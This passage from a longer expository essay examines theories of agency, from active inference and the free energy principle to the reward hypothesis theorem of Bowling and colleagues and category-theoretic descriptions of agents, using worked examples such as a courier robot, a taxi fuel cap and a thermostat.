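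The standard defence is that the free energy principle is not a hypothesis. Roman Leventov, an independent researcher who writes about AI alignment, argues this in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He quotes a paper by Maxwell Ramstead and others that compares the principle to Noether's theorem and the principle of stationary action in physics. Scientists derive models from such principles, say what each part of a model corresponds to in the world, and then test the model. An experiment can count against the model without counting against the principle. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) addresses the related charge that users of the principle mistake their models for the systems they describe.

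This defence answers the charge that the principle is bad science, but it weakens the argument that the principle contains rival theories. If the principle is only a method for building models, a successful model shows that the method can be useful, not that rival theories are special cases of it. A rival may model the same system equally well.

In 2024, Byrnes added the objection that people can want something without expecting it. For example, a runner may want to win but expect to come last. Active inference can represent her if it keeps the outcome she wants separate from the one she expects, as Champion and colleagues do. The universality theorem cannot represent her because it defines her preferences as what will probably happen given how she behaves, so if she always comes last, she counts as preferring last place.

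### Active inference in alignment writing

Alignment researchers have disagreed about how much to expect from active inference. Jan Kulveit, who had written about large language models as atypical active inference agents, said on AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that the theory's supporters claim roughly to have "a super general theory of agency in living systems". He was describing their ambition and did not claim to have proved it.

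Leventov argues for active inference because he wants a theory that applies to agents of any design, since nobody knows what design the first artificial general intelligence will have. He thinks active inference also clarifies concepts that confuse alignment researchers, for example by treating goals as beliefs about the future. He calls it "more generic" than reinforcement learning because it reduces to reinforcement learning in limiting cases, "but the inverse is not true".

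The first half of this comparison has support for planning in a known environment. The second half holds only if reward is defined narrowly, because dynamic programming can reproduce the recursive form of active inference when rewards can include an entropy bonus and depend on the agent's beliefs.

Byrnes and Leventov disagree about how to describe a lizard that seeks warmth when cold and shade when hot. Byrnes supposes that its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm and thinks we should describe it that way. Leventov replies that researchers have to find out which algorithm best predicts the lizard's behaviour. He adds that for precise agents without sensory noise, active inference becomes identical to a form of reinforcement learning that rewards entropy, so either description would work. If the lizard is such an agent, its behaviour cannot be evidence for one theory over the other.

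He also cites DishBrain, an experiment in which neurons grown in a dish received signals from a simulated game of Pong and appeared to learn within five minutes. The experimenters had based the feedback they gave the neurons on active inference. One commenter on Leventov's reply thought the neurons had improved only very slightly and saw no way to rule out that they were doing reinforcement learning.

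In *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, Leventov separates active inference as a design for an agent from active inference as a standard for what agents should be. He writes that no other design can do better by that standard, because the design and the standard share the same mathematics. This is true by definition, so it cannot show that the design is better than reinforcement learning. Leventov allows that another design might meet the standard and also have other qualities engineers want, such as a better source of preferences.

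In his reply to Byrnes, Leventov calls active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency in its current form, though still useful, like Newtonian mechanics. He argues that most thinking systems cannot combine all their beliefs into one coherent Bayesian model, and he looks for a remedy in quantum probability. Infra-Bayesianism also starts from the limits of a single complete model, but he does not mention it in either post, and he does not map active inference onto logical induction.

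The rewriting by Da Costa and colleagues covers almost any policy, so it could cover an infra-Bayesian agent in a finite environment. The maximin agent that refused both the red ticket and the black ticket would then count as preferring refusal in each problem. But the rewriting would discard the credal set that explains both refusals, and it could not predict what the agent would do when offered a third ticket. The rewriting cannot be applied to a logical inductor until somebody adds a rule for making decisions, because a logical inductor takes no actions and so has no $P(a\mid h)$ to rewrite.

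## Two models of a finished unification

Reward maximization can express a goal if and only if the preferences behind the goal satisfy five conditions. The theorem establishing this is one model of a finished containment claim, because it also identifies the goals that reward cannot express. Work in category theory instead puts several theories of agents into one notation without claiming that any of them contains the others.

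### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, the hypothesis implies that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build an intelligent machine.

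*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what the hypothesis requires, without confirming or refuting it. It starts from the preferences of someone with a goal, who compares histories, and lotteries over histories, without reference to any particular environment. A history is a finite sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation and the action that follows it. The environment only limits which lotteries an agent can bring about. One policy is better than another if it leads to a better lottery at every sufficiently long horizon.

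Four of the conditions are the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of a third lottery never changes their order.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

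These axioms guarantee a utility function $u$ over histories. The reward for each step can then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the entire history, so computing it may require remembering all of it. The reward hypothesis is more interesting if the reward depends only on the latest step.

### The condition on time

The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, makes this possible. Here $t\cdot A$ means step $t$ followed by lottery $A$. The condition requires each step $t$ to have a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for all lotteries $A$ and $B$, the preference between $t\cdot A$ and $t\cdot B$ is $\gamma(t)$ times as strong as the preference between $A$ and $B$.

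Lotteries make it possible to compare the strength of preferences. Someone who prefers A to B exactly as strongly as C to D is indifferent between an even lottery over A and D and an even lottery over B and C. With unequal chances, the same idea turns the condition on time into a statement about indifference:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

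Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if some reward function $r$ gives

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every step $t$ and history $h$. The proof is short. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let $A$ be $h$ and $B$ the empty history. The indifference then becomes $u(t\cdot h)=u(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$, and $u(t)$ is the reward. In the other direction, the formula makes $u(t\cdot A)-\gamma(t)u(A)$ equal to $r(t)$ whatever $A$ is, which rearranges into the condition.

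The preferences also determine what kind of reward problem the agent faces. If every discount is 1, the agent maximizes total reward. If every discount is the same number below 1, it maximizes the usual discounted sum of rewards. A discount of 0 ends an episode, because no reward after that step counts.

Suppose a courier robot can deliver a parcel or wait at each step. Its owner values each delivery at 1, multiplied by 0.9 for every step of delay. Delivering at the first step is then worth 1 more than waiting. If the robot waits first, delivering at the second step is worth 0.9 more than waiting again. The difference is also 0.9 if it delivers first, since two deliveries are worth 1.9 and a delivery followed by a wait is worth 1. This goal therefore satisfies the condition with a discount of 0.9 after either first step.

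Now suppose the owner wants exactly one delivery. The outcome is worth 1 if the robot delivers once and 0 otherwise, so the goal satisfies the four standard axioms. With one step left, delivering is better than waiting by 1 if the robot has delivered nothing, but worse by 1 if it has already made a first delivery. The discount for that first delivery would have to be −1, so no reward of the required form expresses the goal.

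The owner can fix this by including a count of deliveries in the description of each step. The first delivery then earns 1, the second earns −1, and later ones earn nothing. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the reward come from a designer who observes more than the agent does. But if each step's description includes the complete history, the condition on time excludes nothing that the standard axioms don't already exclude. The content of the hypothesis therefore depends on how much a step's description may include.

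### Goals that reward cannot express

A longer memory does not help with goals that violate the standard axioms. Suppose a taxi firm maximizes its average daily fares, but may use at most 5 litres of fuel a day on average:

| Plan | Average fares | Average fuel | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 100 | 6 | No |
| Quiet | 50 | 4 | Yes |
| Coin toss: busy or parked | 50 | 3 | Yes |
| Coin toss: quiet or parked | 25 | 2 | Yes |

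The firm prefers the quiet plan to the busy one. But when a coin toss keeps the taxi parked half the time, the firm prefers the busy plan. This violates independence, so no utility function or reward function fits the firm's ranking. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and credit Csaba Szepesvári with showing that constraints of this kind cannot generally be turned into an ordinary reward.

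They respond that such constrained objectives do not always fit their notion of a goal. A critic could answer that a cap on average fuel use is an ordinary purpose, so independence is too strict. The theorem shows that the two sides disagree about independence, but it does not resolve the disagreement.

Penalties for risk raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive a further 0 or 1, and loses three points for each unit of variance in its total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first amount always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1, but a policy without access to the first amount cannot do this. Bowling and colleagues attribute this problem to the condition on time and propose adding the missing information to the state. This fixes the example, but the goal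 also violates independence. A sure 2 scores higher than a sure 0, so independence requires an even chance of 2 or 0 to score higher than a sure 0 as well, but it scores lower, at −2.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* had shown that such rewards cannot express two kinds of task, and the theorem also explains why. One kind requires a particular action in a state that the agent never reaches. Policies that differ only in that state produce the same histories, so Bowling and colleagues treat them as equally good. The other kind requires the agent to act differently in two states, without specifying which action to take in each. The right action in one state then depends on the action in the other, which violates the condition on time.

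Bowling and colleagues also reply to the objection that people do not behave as the standard axioms require. They distinguish having a goal from pursuing it well, and claim only that reward can express goals that are themselves rational. This answers experiments in which people make mistakes, but it does not cover people who, on reflection, still endorse preferences that violate the axioms, or people whose preferences are incomplete.

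### Describing systems by their connections

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies things through the connections between them. A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for joining arrows end to end. In the work below, the arrows are usually processes. In a string diagram, boxes represent processes and wires represent what passes between them.

For example, one box might produce rain with probability 0.3, and a second might take the weather as input and forecast rain on 80 per cent of wet days and 10 per cent of dry ones. Joining the boxes gives a forecast of rain with probability $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.1=0.31$. The same diagram can describe a theory without probabilities if each box lists only which outputs are possible for each input.

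A functor is a translation between categories that respects joining, meaning that translating two boxes and then joining them gives the same result as joining them first and then translating the whole. The translation rule is therefore fixed before anyone builds a particular system, unlike a utility function constructed from a policy that is already known.

### Learning and games in one framework

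*Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) uses one kind of two-way process to describe both neural networks and games. In the forward direction, the process takes an input and a setting chosen by a controller, and produces an output. In the backward direction, it takes feedback on the output and passes some of it to the controller. In a neural network, the setting is the network's weights and the feedback indicates how to change them. In a game, the setting is a player's strategy and the feedback is a payoff.

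The extension to games adds a rule stating which choices an agent accepts, given how choices lead to outcomes. A payoff maximizer accepts only the best choices. When two agents play, a pair of choices is a solution if each agent accepts its own choice given the other's. For two payoff maximizers, these solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria in which neither agent randomizes.

Separating the agent from the game lets researchers change one and keep the other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two separate maximizers both defect, but a single agent that makes both moves and maximizes the total cooperates on both, which gives the highest total, 4. Earlier work on "open games", which researchers can build by joining smaller games, did not separate agents from decisions. Capucci and colleagues give a functor from their games to open games. The functor cannot be reversed because an open game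 does not record who makes which decision.

They also describe a generative adversarial network as two controllers adjusting their settings in opposite directions. One neural network produces fake images, and the other learns to detect them. But they prove nothing about when such training reaches an equilibrium. Game theory and machine learning share a notation here, but no theorem shows that solutions in one carry over to the other.

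In *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, Smithe (2021) extends open games to systems studied in neuroscience and statistical machine learning. He proves that Bayesian updates have the same two-way structure as open games. Suppose rain makes roads wet and wet roads make buses late. Someone who sees a late bus can update the probability that the road is wet, then use the result to update the probability that it rained. This gives the same answer as calculating the probability of rain directly from the late bus.

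### Active inference as a diagram

Tull, Kleiner and Smithe (2023), in *Active Inference in String Diagrams*, draw an active inference agent's model as a diagram that leads from plans through hidden states to observations. The agent treats its preferences as if they were a future observation and infers which plan it must be following. If it uses an exact form of updating named after Judea Pearl, it weights each plan by multiplying the plan's prior probability, the probability of the present observation, and the average preference for what the plan will bring.

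This calculation is usually too expensive, so Tull and colleagues derive the standard free energy formula from it through a series of approximations. They acknowledge that nobody has established good limits on the error. The error can matter even in a very small problem. Take the earlier heater, whose high setting always warms the room and whose low setting does so 80 per cent of the time, as often as the agent wants. If the two settings are equally likely beforehand, the agent's plan depends on the method:

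| Method | High setting | Low setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl updating | 54% | 46% |
| Jeffrey updating | 44% | 56% |
| Free energy formula | 44% | 56% |

Pearl updating favours the high setting because its average preference is 0.8, against $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ for the low one. The free energy formula favours the low setting, as before. Jeffrey updating (after Richard Jeffrey) works out how likely each setting is given each possible outcome, then averages the results, weighted by the preferences. It agrees with the free energy formula here only because the low setting matches the preferences exactly.

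Pearl and Jeffrey updating always give the same result when the agent makes a definite observation, the case most of the literature covers. They can differ when the input is a distribution of preferences. Tull and colleagues leave open which rule suits active inference.

The diagram also shows that preferences in active inference must add up to 1, whereas rewards in reinforcement learning can take any value. Tull and colleagues note that Pearl updating can use either. With a value of 1 for a warm room and 0 for a cold one, an agent using Pearl updating would choose the high setting 56 per cent of the time, while a reward maximizer would always choose it.

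The main new theorems of Tull and colleagues concern variational free energy, the quantity an agent minimizes when it updates its beliefs. If a model consists of smaller models joined in sequence or side by side, its total free energy is the sum of the parts. Tull and colleagues conclude that a brain could minimize the total by minimizing free energy in each part. But in a sequence, the beliefs of one part are the observations of the next, so a change that lowers one part's free energy may raise its neighbour's by more. Minimizing each part without regard to the others may therefore fail to minimize the total.

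### When a physical system counts as an agent

The preceding work assumes an agent with beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask when an observer may attribute beliefs and goals to a physical system. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) The observer assigns a probability distribution over hidden states to each internal state of the system. As the system receives inputs and changes state, the assigned distributions must change as Bayes' theorem requires. If the system's actions are also optimal given those beliefs, the observer can interpret it as solving the POMDP. Biehl and Virgo point out that this is only one way to define having a goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) takes another approach, based on outward behaviour rather than internal states.

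Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replace probabilities with sets of possible states. An observer picks a "good set" of situations, each combining a state of the agent with a state of its environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset that the combined system never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the agent having consistent beliefs about its environment, under which its goal is always satisfied.

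Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees, turns it off at 21, and leaves it as it was at 20. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, the temperature always stays between 19 and 21. The temperature is 19 or 20 whenever the heater is on, and 20 or 21 whenever the heater is off. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21.

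These beliefs change consistently, though they can lose detail. If the heater is on and the sensor then reads 20, someone who had believed "19 or 20" could deduce that the temperature is now exactly 20. The thermostat stays on, so its attributed belief is still "19 or 20". The definition allows this as long as the belief does not exclude the true state.

If an electrician wires the thermostat backwards, so that it turns the heater on at 21 and off at 19, the temperature leaves the range from any starting point, and no interpretation can make the thermostat a good regulator of that range. But if the observer counts every temperature as good, even the miswired thermostat is a good regulator. As with the preferences in active inference, the claim has content only if someone sets the goal beforehand.

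The beliefs may also be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state and therefore only one belief, however complicated its surroundings. The theorem is weaker than the world-model theorems for agents that can pursue many goals, because it does not show that the agent's internal state carries any information about its environment.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, come closest to moving a result between theories. In control theory, the internal model principle states that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that counteracts outside disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them, meaning a simplified copy that changes in step with the original. Baltieri and colleagues show that every such model can also be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner that reasons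 about what is possible.

Suppose the tide cycles through high, falling, low and rising, while a controller alternates between two states. An observer can interpret one state as "high or low" and the other as "falling or rising". This interpretation stays correct even though the controller never measures the tide. Baltieri and colleagues note that reasoners obtained this way never really use their inputs. They therefore regard the control theorists' notion of a model as a special case of Bayesian interpretation.

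### Boundaries and common notation

The reward theorem applies directly to other theories in this debate. Nash bargaining can rank a lottery above each of its possible outcomes, which violates independence, so no reward function for single outcomes reproduces its rankings. The active inference agent with the heater also violates independence, because it prefers an 80 per cent chance of warmth to either certain warmth or certain cold.

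A reward maximizer with an entropy bonus can still imitate that agent. The bonus is about 0.50 for the low setting. With a different heater that warmed the room only 60 per cent of the time on low, the bonus would rise to 0.67, although the agent's preferences had not changed. Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment, so a reward that has to change with the heater does not express the goal in their sense.

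Categorical frameworks do not exclude agents in this way. Capucci and colleagues' rule for accepting choices can describe a payoff maximizer, an agent that accepts everything, or the robot that follows recorded coin flips. It can also describe a maximin agent, if each outcome is a list of expected payoffs, one for each distribution in the credal set, and the agent accepts the choices whose lowest expected payoff is highest. Writing these agents in the same form does not help predict which of them anyone will meet, and a regret bound for one does not apply to the others.

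The common notation is still useful for locating disagreements, such as the one between Pearl and Jeffrey updating. Tull and colleagues hope that later work will go beyond recasting known results. Such work could start from the correspondence between a set of possible states and the credal set of all distributions over those states. The thermostat's belief that the temperature is 19 or 20 could then serve as part of an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, though Virgo and colleagues do not make that connection.
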